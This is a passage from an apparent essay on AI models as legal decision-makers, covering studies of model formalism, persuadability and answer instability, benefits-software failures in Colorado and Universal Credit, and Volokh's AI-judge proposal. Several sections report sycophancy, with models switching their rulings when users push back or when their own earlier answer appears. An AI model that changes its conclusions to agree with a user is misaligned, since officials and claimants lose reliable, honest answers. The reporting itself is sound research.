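Judges would be right about 52% of the time if they guessed between the two possible answers, but also if they always preferred Nebraska law, wherever the accident happened. With 61 judges, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points either way, so the figure is also compatible with a modest tendency to follow the law. Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had at best weak evidence that the law mattered, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the result.

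GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but the task was narrow. Under the Wyoming rule, the model had to identify where the accident happened and apply that state's law. Under the South Dakota standard, "correct" means the result that a straightforward reading of the doctrine supports, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who reached another result might have been using the discretion a standard allows. The original experiment had also been public since 2022, so GPT-5's training data may have included the case or discussions of it.

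The result is good evidence that a strong model can apply a known ranking rule reliably. An open conflict has no correct answer to score against, so the experiment cannot show how a model would handle one.

### Law or justice, as instructed

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied a conflict found in nearly every legal system, between applying a rule as written and doing justice in the particular case. They ran six experiments with short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions. They tested three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and human participants who included laypeople, legal professionals and judges.

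People balanced law and justice, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose a statute gives claimants thirteen months to apply, and a claimant misses the deadline by a week because the agency misled her. Some officials would refuse her claim and others would look for a way to accept it. More would probably refuse if she were two years late. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would refuse her claim if instructed to apply the law and accept it if instructed to do justice, however late she was. The size of the injustice would make little difference, so whoever wrote the instructions would have settled the conflict between law and justice before she applied.

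Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, among other models, and reversed its formalism by asking for justice instead of law. That formalism had looked like a fixed trait in the first experiment, because no prompt that Posner and Saran tried would shift it. Two milder changes, asking a model to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, made it somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Small shifts like these are easier to detect with 50,000 decisions. An instruction can also name a theory of interpretation, as in the simulated Supreme Court cases that Coan and Surden (2025) used.

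Although GPT-4o had followed precedent closely in the war crimes experiment in *Judge AI*, giving the models precedents had little effect on their answers in Katz and Zamir's cases. Perhaps the written rule in those cases had already determined the answers. If so, the two findings are consistent, because the models in both studies followed whichever authority seemed to decide the case most directly.

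### Consistent within a model, different between models

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is mostly good for claimants, because their results would depend less on which official handled their case. But a mistaken reading of the rule would affect every claimant in the same way, and there would be no lenient official whose decisions might expose the mistake.

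Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice about a standard puzzle in contract law. One party could earn more by breaking a contract, even after paying the other side enough to leave it no worse off. Some legal scholars think the party should break the contract, since somebody gains and nobody loses, while others think people should keep their promises. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

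The models in that experiment were advising a party rather than judging a case, but the puzzle is close to an open conflict between policy goals. Each of the two models gave almost the same answer every time, but their answers were opposite. Someone who tested only GPT-5 would see perfect consistency and might conclude that its answer was right. An agency that bought one of these models over the other would in effect be choosing between two views of contract, probably without discussing either.

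Judges have wide discretion in sentencing, and there too a model's consistency can look like accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, because nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper suggests models may therefore be able to sentence more accurately than judges.

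This has some merit, but it owes more to arithmetic than to legal skill. Suppose five judges would give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years. The average is four years, and the judges are on average 1.2 years away from it. If that average is the benchmark, a model that always answered four years would match it exactly. The model would also do at least as well as the typical judge against any other benchmark, because the average of several numbers is never further from a target than the numbers are on average. If the right sentence were six years, for example, the model would be off by two years, and so would the judges on average. A clerk with a table of past sentences could do as well. The comparison shows that a model can reproduce the middle of current practice, which would reduce differences between judges, but not whether that practice strikes the right balance between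 punishment and rehabilitation.

### Were the judges wrong?

How models compare with judges depends on how one interprets the judges' departures from the law. A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, offers two interpretations, that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the machine.

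Posner and Saran lean towards the second. They argue that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students, and that GPT-4o decided like a student. The judges' departures may then reflect something people learn on the bench, such as when applying precedent strictly would be unjust. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?"

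The comparison with students does not show that sympathy is what makes judges better, because the two groups also differ in age, experience and how recently they studied doctrine. Judges may be better for other reasons and also be swayed by sympathy. Katz and Zamir's results weaken the argument further. Their participants included laypeople, so a willingness to balance law against justice does not seem to come only from years on the bench.

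The judges' written reasons also count against the generous reading. If the judges thought a sympathetic defendant deserved a different result, they could have said so and explained why the law allowed it. Their opinions instead discussed the precedent, although it had no detectable effect on their decisions. An appeal court cannot review a consideration that the judge left out of the opinion.

A defender of the judges could answer that legal opinions have never fully explained how judges decide. In his lecture, Posner called the gap between how judges decide and how they justify their decisions the "paradox of the official story". Models learn the official story because their training data contains the published opinions and not the motives behind them. If judges respond to sympathy but write only about precedent, a model trained on their opinions will learn that only precedent counts, which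 would help explain the models' formalism.

The car accident case is harder to defend in this way. The judges reached the correct result only about half the time, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy explained the rest. The Wyoming rule also gave them little discretion. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes. These look like ordinary errors by people who had less than an hour and worked without their usual help from clerks. Under the South Dakota standard, some departures may have been legitimate.

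The two experiments do not support one general account of human judging. In the first, judges responded to a sympathetic defendant, and whether they should have done so depends on what judges are for. In the second, many of them probably got the law wrong. A model that applies rules accurately would have helped the judges in the second experiment, at least as a check.

### Hard questions and skilled advocates

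Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, looked for cases without an agreed answer. They used appeals in which at least one judge dissented, reasoning that a question must have been hard if competent judges disagreed about it. They took five of these split decisions from each of three courts: the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

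Suttle and Lillis measured how far arguments sway a model that acts as a judge. A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties, but the result should not depend too much on which side has the better lawyer. They had four models write arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. These advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they chose because some are more persuasive than others. Twenty judges, made up of different models and reasoning settings, then decided about 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

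Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, every advocate would win about half of its trials. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half, so an advocate that beats another 75% of the time gives a score of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

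In one follow-up test, the researchers repeated some of the trials with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In another, each judge decided a case without any arguments and then received a single argument for the side it had ruled against, with or without its earlier answer in the conversation. The table gives the results for six of the twenty judges.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Switched after one opposing argument | Switched when its earlier answer was included |
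|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, higher reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76% | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The follow-up figures in the first row come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

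GPT-5-nano ranks as the most independent judge in the table on the first measure, but it resisted the better advocate because it could not tell which argument was better. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its result in 58% of trials, while a coin toss would change it in about 50%. It also switched sides in most cases after hearing a single opposing argument. The larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic switched much less often in that test, which suggests that they had formed a view of the case.

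Suttle and Lillis treat the effect of order as evidence that models react to something legally irrelevant. The evidence is clear for some models. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases, well below the 18% that changed when the order did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, which implies that between 8% and 15% of identical pairs would disagree anyway, so the 11% of its answers that changed with the order could be ordinary variation.

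The two Claude models in the table were far more likely to switch sides when the conversation included their own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, since an argument that follows the model's answer looks like disagreement from the user. Presenting both sides at once largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. An official who receives a draft from such a model and then argues with it may get the opposite answer without giving a good reason.

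It is less certain whether the stronger advocates won on substance or style. If substance matters, an advocate should do better when given a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight head-to-head tests, the version with the summary won more often, though mostly by small margins. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100, hardly more than the 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the model judges were apparently responding to something the graduates did not value.

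Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis point out that this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them. With most judges, submissions that opened with a precedent won more often, as one would expect if a good precedent makes a strong case. With Gemini 3 Pro and with GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning, they lost more often, and the paper does not explain why.

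The larger models clearly favoured one party in most of these cases, whoever argued them. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning significantly favoured one party in 11 of the 15 cases, but that party had won in the real court in only five of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the real winner in six of 13, and Gemini 3 Pro in six of 12. The disagreements with the courts aren't necessarily mistakes, because at least one judge had dissented in every case. GPT-5 gave the researchers' answer every time on the car accident, a question that doctrine answers, but comparable models matched the majority only about half the time on these questions that had divided the judges.

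Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so they could not say whether these models are more or less easily swayed than the judges they might assist. They also note that how persuadable a model should be is a political question, since a legal system may want to protect people who cannot argue well for themselves.

### Asking the same question twice

A simpler test of stability is to repeat a question without changing anything. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases, each with two parties, the facts and the competing arguments. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. At that setting a model should give the same answer each time, or nearly so. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes named different winners when the same question was repeated.

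Katz and Zamir found less variation in models than in people, which is compatible with this result because the two studies measure different things. Katz and Zamir compared models with people on short cases where the instruction told the model what to prioritize, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared each model with itself on questions chosen for their difficulty. A model can be more consistent than a group of officials on the first kind of case and still change its answers on the second. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that predicting who should win requires a full account of every issue in a case, so an unstable answer cannot be traced to any single question of interpretation.

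A judge might also decide a close case differently on another day, but a judge normally decides a case once, whereas anyone with access to a model can ask it again. An official who dislikes the first answer can rerun the model until it gives the other one, and keep only that answer in the file. Recording every run would address this and also show which cases are close for the model.

### Two precedents of equal rank

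No published experiment from 2026 appears to give language models two binding precedents of equal rank with opposite results and ask them to decide a new case. The split decisions come nearest, but judges can disagree about how to read a statute or apply a single precedent even when no two authorities conflict. The formal models described earlier can represent such a conflict exactly, so the cases would not be hard to write.

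Researchers could use the late benefit claim to test whether a model applies the rule that the earlier judgment controls when the prompt places both in the Eighth Circuit. Swapping the judgments' dates should change which one the model follows, but swapping their order in the prompt should not. A model that fails the first check either does not know the rule or does not apply it, and one that fails the second is reacting to the layout of the prompt. Both checks could be scored as objectively as the car accident case.

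If both judgments in the prompt instead come from the English Court of Appeal, and the same court is deciding the new case, there is no correct choice between them. Researchers could still record whether the model identifies the conflict and describes the choice as open, or presents one judgment as if it settled the matter. They could also check how often its choice changes between identical runs, and whether different models choose differently. Giving the same files to judges or benefits officials would provide the human comparison that Suttle and Lillis's study lacks.

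## How designers, instructions and software settle the choice in advance

If one model follows Case 1 and another follows Case 2, an agency that installs the first has probably decided the late benefit claim before the claimant applies, even if nobody at the agency has read either judgment. Other decisions about a system can have the same effect, and the people who make them may not think of them as legal decisions.

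### The conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, propose a "law of conservation of judgment". They argue that value judgments about what a constitution means can move from one person or stage to another but do not disappear. A judge who asks a language model whether a law is constitutional may avoid choosing a theory of interpretation, but the answer then depends on how she worded the question and how the developer trained the model.

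GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave opposite answers when asked whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house uninvited under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. They disagreed because only one of them took the word "soldier" literally, and each gave persuasive reasons. Someone who asked only one model would not have noticed that there was a choice to make.

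The comparison with physics is loose, as Coan and Surden admit. Some legal questions, such as whether a person is over 18, require little judgment, and a clear rule can replace thousands of separate judgments with one. So the total amount of judgment isn't really conserved. But the argument holds for an open conflict, because no accepted rule settles it and any answer must favour one side for some other reason.

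### Two Supreme Court cases under different instructions

Coan and Surden used two disputes to test the effect of instructions. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled its precedents protecting a right to abortion. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected the use of race in university admissions, which its precedent *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) had allowed.

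They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as a Supreme Court justice and decide both questions as the law stood on 1 June 2022, before either ruling. One prompt named no method, and another asked for liberal living constitutionalism, which lets the Constitution's meaning develop over time. Two asked for originalism, which reads the text as the public understood it when it was adopted.

The short originalist prompt only named the method. The long one added that original meaning is often uncertain and counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, the judge could consider other factors, including precedent and moral reasoning.

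| Instruction | Abortion precedents | Admissions precedent |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Keep | Keep |
| Living constitutionalism | Keep | Keep |
| Originalism, short description | Overrule | Overrule |
| Originalism, long description | Keep | Overrule |

The two models agreed on every answer. The last entry is doubtful because Coan and Surden's table of results shows both models overruling *Grutter* under the long description, but they write in the text that both models kept it.

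In the abortion case, adding a few sentences about originalism reversed the result. Both descriptions are recognisable versions of the theory, so an official who writes "apply originalism" into a system's instructions still has to choose which version it should apply. The 75% threshold was also a choice, because Lawrence Solum, the scholar whose work was used, put it somewhere between 60% and 90%.

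The admissions case suggests that a model may also apply a method other than the one in the prompt. According to Coan and Surden, most academics think that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows affirmative action, yet both models rejected it when told to be originalists. Coan and Surden suspect that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. Not every originalist would accept the academics' view, so this is only a possible explanation.

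Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments to each answer, such as that the Constitution never mentions abortion. Both models reversed themselves all eight times. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, but their example prompt listed arguments for only one side and ended by telling the model to rewrite its decision. A model could easily treat that instruction as a request for a different decision. Asking for a rewrite without new arguments would have helped separate the two explanations.

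They present the exercise as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and both models are now old. Katz and Zamir's 50,000 decisions, which involved somewhat newer models, are better evidence for the effect of instructions. The reversals may be less typical, since some of the newer models in Suttle and Lillis's trials seldom switched sides after one opposing argument.

### Where someone can fix the answer

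An agency that sets up a language model for late benefit claims could influence the result in several places, often without meaning to.

| Decision about the system | Possible effect on the late benefit claim |
|---|---|
| How the developer trains the model | The model tends to side with claimants, or with officials, when the law is open |
| What the standing instructions contain | "Apply deadlines strictly" favours the agency |
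| Which sources the search returns, and in what order | If it returns only Case 2, the conflict disappears and the claimant loses |
| How the system reads an unclear word by default | If "misled" covers only deliberate deception, an honest mistake in the agency's letter doesn't count |
| What the screen shows | A single answer hides the fact that another run might differ |
| Which model the agency buys | Two models with the same instructions and sources favour different sides |

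Standing instructions are text that the supplier or the agency adds to every request, usually where the official cannot see it. Search results can be just as hard to see. Coan and Surden note that specialised legal systems automatically find relevant material and add it to the user's question. This usually makes answers more accurate, but the official doesn't know exactly what the model was asked. The order of the material may also matter, since reversing the order of the parties' arguments changed some models' decisions in Suttle and Lillis's trials.

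Finally, designers decide how to present the answer. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who consulted chatbots about whether the term "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. A standard chat window shows one answer from one model, which hides how much the answers vary. Nielsen and colleagues recommend tools that show many answers side by side and keep a record of them.

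They also hypothesize that judges will turn to language models mostly in hard cases, although most researchers expect the benefits to come from routine ones. If this hypothesis is right, judges will rely on these systems most when the authorities conflict, which is also when the settings in the table have the most influence.

Coan and Surden advise users to ask the same question in several ways, and to ask the model for competing views and the assumptions behind its answer. An official who did this might well discover that "misled" can be read in two ways. But the assumptions a model lists may not be the ones that produced its answer, and rewording a question does not reveal a standing instruction.

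### Choosing a supplier

The best evidence that buying a model can amount to a legal choice is the breach-of-contract experiment, in which GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. According to the Vanderbilt Law School article, a Gemini Pro model recommended it 71.3% of the time. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract became profitable, about $2,001, but their recommendations differed, perhaps because their developers had trained them to treat promises differently.

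A buyer may not be able to remove the differences between models with instructions, because the same instruction affected each model differently. When told to act as the client's lawyer, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often, and GPT-5 recommended it just as often as before. An agency that tests its instructions on one model and then changes supplier cannot assume they will work the same way.

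John Rizner, who ran the experiment with Matthew Krzus and works for a legal software company, recommends disclosing models and prompts and checking important advice on several systems. He also suggests that the parties to a contract agree in advance on a "model of record". That could work for two businesses, but a benefits claimant can't negotiate which model the agency uses, so her case would need another process for choosing the model and publishing that choice.

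### Colorado's benefits system

Conventional software can also settle legal questions in advance, without training or prompts. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. Even if an agency consults the public about a rule, the code determines what happens to each claim.

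Colorado uses one computer system, the Colorado Benefits Management System, to manage its public benefits. NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group, says the state launched it prematurely, causing massive delays and loss of benefits. Claimants sued in 2004 and later that year won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that required the state to clear its backlog, process claims on time and give people better notices. Settlements followed, but the problems continued.

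When a state checks who still qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, it aims to remove people who no longer qualify and keep insuring those who do. While it is still processing someone's documents, it cannot be sure of doing both. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) reports that many people lost their insurance after the pandemic because the system failed to recognise that they had submitted documents and to keep them enrolled while county staff processed them. In those cases, the system put removal ahead of continued insurance, whether or not any official wanted that.

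The letters made this harder to challenge. The same brief cites a 2023 audit, which found that more than 85% of the people who lost benefits for not providing information had never been told what information the state needed. It was also hard for county staff to catch mistakes. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a moderately complex application could take them through 80 screens and require them to copy data by hand between screens.

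These failures alone do not show who made the mistake. A programmer may have misread a rule, the state may have specified it badly, or an official may have entered the wrong data, and the claimant would receive the same letter in each case. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy campaigns for reform, so its account of the cause deserves some caution. But the State of Colorado acknowledged in a document from an economic downturn that technological limits were still keeping residents from receiving benefits properly.

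Correction has been slow and has come from several sources. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food assistance. Sjoberg Evashenk's *Medicaid Client Correspondence*, an audit of the state's letters, recommended programming changes, and the department agreed. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly required the state to replace the technology with modules built on published standards and to keep control of the system's direction.

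Tennessee had problems similar to Colorado's. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* describes a ruling against the state, whose system often failed to load the right data or assigned people to the wrong household.

### Pay dates and Universal Credit

In England, a program followed the regulations, but claimants still lost money unlawfully. Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, falls as earnings rise. At the time of the dispute, if claimants had children or limited ability to work, the program ignored the first part of their monthly wages (the work allowance) and deducted 63% of the rest from their benefit.

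The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned which wages belong to which benefit month, known as an assessment period. The first period starts on the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson, a school canteen worker, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods began on the last day of each calendar month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend, her wages arrived before the new period began and fell into the previous one. That period could then contain two months' wages and the next one none.

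The effect does not even out. Suppose a claimant earns £776 a month and has a work allowance of £192, the 2018 figure.

| | First period | Second period | Total deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £368 | £368 | £736 |
| Both wages in the first period | £857 | £0 | £857 |

In the second row, the computer applies the allowance only once because the second period has no wages, so the claimant loses about £121. Someone with Ms Johnson's dates went without the allowance in four periods in 2018, losing about £484 over the year. Her own estimate was £500. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, gives a loss of £1,168 for four such periods at the higher 2020 allowance, but that counts the whole allowance. The claimant would lose 63% of that in benefit, or about £736.

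The benefit also varied widely from month to month. Claire Woods, another of the four claimants, received £64 after one period with two wages and well over £1,000 after periods with none. She turned down a promotion because of the problem.

The regulation required the calculation "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". The first court to hear the case thought "based on" allowed adjustments for wages that related to a different month. The Court of Appeal reluctantly disagreed, partly because the scheme depended on a computer making the calculation. The first court's reading could have required officials to decide which month every bonus or lump sum belonged to.

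But the judges also held that it was irrational for the minister not to add an exception for wages that employers paid early because of a weekend or bank holiday. The problem was predictable, might affect 85,000 claimants, and discouraged the work that the benefit was supposed to encourage. The government argued that a change would be too expensive. One of its witnesses thought that software able to change assessment periods would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum cost of solving the problem at about £7.35 million. The court did not accept that it was impossible to modify the program to recognise two similar wages in one period.

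Government papers from 2011 and 2012 contain no sign that anyone had told ministers about the problem. The Minister for Welfare Reform had favoured letting people with monthly wages align their assessment period with their payday, and officials had told him they were working on ways to detect unusual changes in earnings. The final system had neither feature. Nobody seems to have weighed simple calculation against fair treatment of these claimants, and the program applied the result every month.

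The government chose not to appeal. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records that on 20 October 2020 a minister introduced legislation that let the department move a wage into another assessment period. Claimants cannot count on such a correction, because English courts rarely find a decision irrational. Meers describes another case that year in which a claimant failed to show that Universal Credit's method of calculating housing costs was irrational, although it did not reflect the full annual rent.

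### When a US agency follows a court it disagrees with

The US Social Security Administration applies one reading of the law across the country, but a federal appeals court may adopt a different one for its own circuit. Under the agency's *Application of circuit court law*, when it decides that a court's holding conflicts with its own reading and it does not seek, or does not win, further review, it must publish an acquiescence ruling that explains how it will apply the decision to claims in that circuit. It keeps its national reading everywhere else.

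Suppose the late benefit claim were for Social Security, and the agency's national policy was to refuse claimants it had misled, but one circuit had ruled in their favor. The claimant would win in that circuit and lose elsewhere on the same facts. The acquiescence ruling does not remove this difference, but claimants can see from it which rule applies to them and why. A programmer could also use it directly, because it specifies the circuit, the issue and the rule.

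After receiving the court's decision, the agency normally has 120 days to release a ruling for publication. During that time it identifies pending claims that the ruling might affect, and later notifies those claimants. If it decided a claim in the meantime, the claimant can ask for a new decision by showing that the ruling could change the result.

The agency can later challenge the court's reading, but generally only after a specific event, such as other circuits adopting the agency's reading or the Supreme Court casting doubt on the original decision. The agency's General Counsel must agree after consulting the Department of Justice, and the agency must publish a notice explaining why it is bringing the challenge. When the agency applies its own reading to a claim selected for the challenge, its decision must explain how the claim would have come out under the court's reading. Few automated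 systems give claimants a comparable explanation.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the agency itself decides whether a court's holding conflicts with its policy. If it sees no conflict, it publishes no acquiescence ruling. Social Security Administration (2016) guidance gives its judges standard wording for cases where a claimant relies on a circuit decision that has no such ruling. The claimant can still appeal to a court, but that takes time. The Social Security Administration (1997) dates the first version of its acquiescence policy to 1985 and notes that the details evolved over the following five years.

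### Who chose, and who could see it

| | Who made the choice | What outsiders could see | How it was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | State officials, programmers or both | Delays, faulty letters and lost benefits | Lawsuits, audits, repayment and a law replacing the technology |
| Universal Credit | Ministers, largely by omission | The regulation, but no warning about pay dates | A court judgment and amended regulations |
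| Acquiescence rulings | The agency, under published rules | The conflict, the rule and the reasons | Further litigation, legislation or a new agency notice |

In the Universal Credit case, anyone could read regulation 54, but a claimant would have had to combine it with her payday, the date of her claim and a calendar to discover that she would lose money. Jobcentre staff did not warn any of the four claimants. If the department had run the program on a year of ordinary paydays and published the results, the problem would have been obvious before anyone claimed.

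A published rule also has an identifiable author. Ms Johnson could sue the minister responsible for the regulations, and claimants who dislike an acquiescence ruling know which agency issued it. The developer who shaped how a model treats promises has no comparable duty to answer to the people whose claims the model affects. OPTN's published weights for lung transplants show that a public body can disclose this kind of choice even when it involves a lot of mathematics.

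### Human judges have unstated methods too

Coan and Surden accept the objection that human judges also rely on methods they don't disclose. They discuss the legal realists, American scholars who argued in the early twentieth century that judges make policy, and later critics who thought that judges often conceal this. The war crimes experiment gives the critics some support, since the judges responded to a sympathetic defendant but did not mention sympathy in their reasons. Disqualifying decision-makers for hidden preferences would disqualify many judges too.

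A setting in a program affects every claimant at once, whereas a judge's preferences affect only the cases she hears. Rules applied by hand can reach just as far, and clerks applying regulation 54 without computers would have produced the same losses. Lord Justice Underhill made a similar point in *Johnson*, saying that large benefit systems need simple rules whether or not they use computers. With a language model, however, a supplier can introduce a rule of this reach without the consultation or publication that a public body would normally need.

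Software should be easier to test than judges. Researchers can run a program thousands of times and change a single fact, which they can't do with a judge's past cases. This is how they discovered that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disagree about contracts. But the test is useful only if outsiders can use the same version with the same instructions and sources. The developers of both models in Coan and Surden's simulation had released newer versions by the time the article went to press.

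Judges' written reasons are an imperfect record of how they decided, but they give other people something definite to challenge. In January 2019 the first court in *Johnson* explained how it read the words "based on", so the government could argue that this reading would make the scheme unworkable. Seventeen months later the Court of Appeal rejected that reading. A language model also writes reasons, but if a standing instruction determined the outcome of the claim, an appeal against those reasons may never reach the instruction.

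## Whether deciding well is enough to entitle a system to choose

Developers may fix many of the faults described so far and produce a model that recognises overrulings, ignores the order of the arguments and runs on published instructions. Courts would still have to ask whether such a model should be allowed to decide cases. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that it should. He imagined a program that could write legal arguments as persuasively as a lawyer, which no program could do at the time, and claimed that the same technology could then produce judges.

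### A blind competition between judges

Volokh's argument has four premises:

1. People value judges for what they produce, namely sound decisions and opinions that explain them. How a judge arrives at them matters only as a means to that end.
2. Experts can compare opinions without knowing who wrote them.
3. If a program's opinions persuade the experts at least as often as an average judge's do, the program is no worse at judging.
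4. A candidate who is no worse at judging, and is cheaper and faster, is an acceptable judge.

Volokh proposes comparing the program with human judges in a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and perhaps ten human judges write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program only has to match the average of the people it would replace, who for a supreme court are experienced appeal judges.

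He uses persuasion as the standard because lawyers disagree about which decisions are correct. A panel member has to end up agreeing with an opinion's result, not just admire its legal craft.

A program that can write persuasive briefs needs only one more ability to act as a judge. It writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each opinion is, and adopts the result with the strongest one. In Volokh's notation, M(r) is the most persuasive opinion for a result r, and P measures persuasiveness. The program chooses a result a if there is no other result b for which

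P(M(b)) > P(M(a))

Volokh would introduce such programs gradually, first having them draft opinions for judges to review. If judges almost never needed to change the drafts, courts could let the programs decide alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work after making her a partner. Businesses could try the programs in arbitration first, and consumer and business groups could agree on test cases that an AI arbitrator must decide acceptably. Volokh also requires protection against hacking and a separate test of fact-finding, using cases where the organisers know the truth.

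### Judges who develop the law

Appeal judges also make law, for instance when they fill a gap in a statute. Volokh would apply the same test to them. He points out that most of this work is technical, and that about half of the US Supreme Court's decisions are unanimous.

Volokh accepts that the test is weaker when a judge makes a new rule, because the judge has to predict the rule's effects and the panel's own predictions may be poor. A program could win because its forecasts sound plausible to people who are bad at forecasting. He answers that human judges and the people who appoint them have the same limitation.

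Panels with different legal philosophies would also prefer different programs. Volokh would therefore let developers offer rival programs and keep the selection political. Elected politicians could serve on the panel, or voters could elect the experts who do. Panel members might serve for eighteen years, with a new competition between programs every three years. Volokh suggests that a council of people could review the program's decisions on the most divisive questions, such as abortion. Its members might be chosen for their wisdom rather than their legal skill, because such cases call for moral or political judgment.

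This exception depends on how much the public cares about a question, not on whether existing law answers it. Existing law doesn't resolve the conflict in the late benefit claim, but few people outside the agency would hear of it, so under Volokh's scheme the program would probably settle it.

### Consistency, cost and access

The argument from consistency is strongest when the law permits either result, because treating equal claimants equally is then the main thing an agency can still get right. Two careful officials can treat equal claimants differently simply because they disagree. Volokh would also check a program for bias by giving it the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex.

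But any fixed rule can provide consistency. The Eighth Circuit follows the earlier of two conflicting decisions, which treats equal claimants equally without an AI judge. Volokh's three-year competitions could also make rulings less consistent, since a new program might follow Case 2 where the old one followed Case 1.

The argument from cost is stronger. Volokh expects AI judges to make courts cheaper, faster and more accessible to people on low and middle incomes. AI judges should be compared with the hearing such people get now, which may be far from ideal. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, describes the Board of Immigration Appeals, where members of a US agency review immigration judges' decisions. Its caseload has required each member to decide about five appeals per working day. In 2005 a federal appeals court complained that it had reversed the Board, at least in part,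 in 40% of the cases it had reviewed over the previous year. An immigrant whose appeal gets an hour or two of attention hardly receives the careful human reasoning that opponents of AI judges defend, and someone who can't afford to bring a case receives none.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) replies that courts are slow because governments choose to underfund them, so backlogs and AI judges are not the only options. Governments could indeed hire more judges, but until they do, waiting for a better solution harms the people whose cases are delayed.

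The access argument doesn't show that the program should have the final word, because a program that drafts decisions for an official would save much of the same time. Volokh would give the program the final word because a judge who reviews the drafts can bring her own prejudices back in.

### Whether only the result matters

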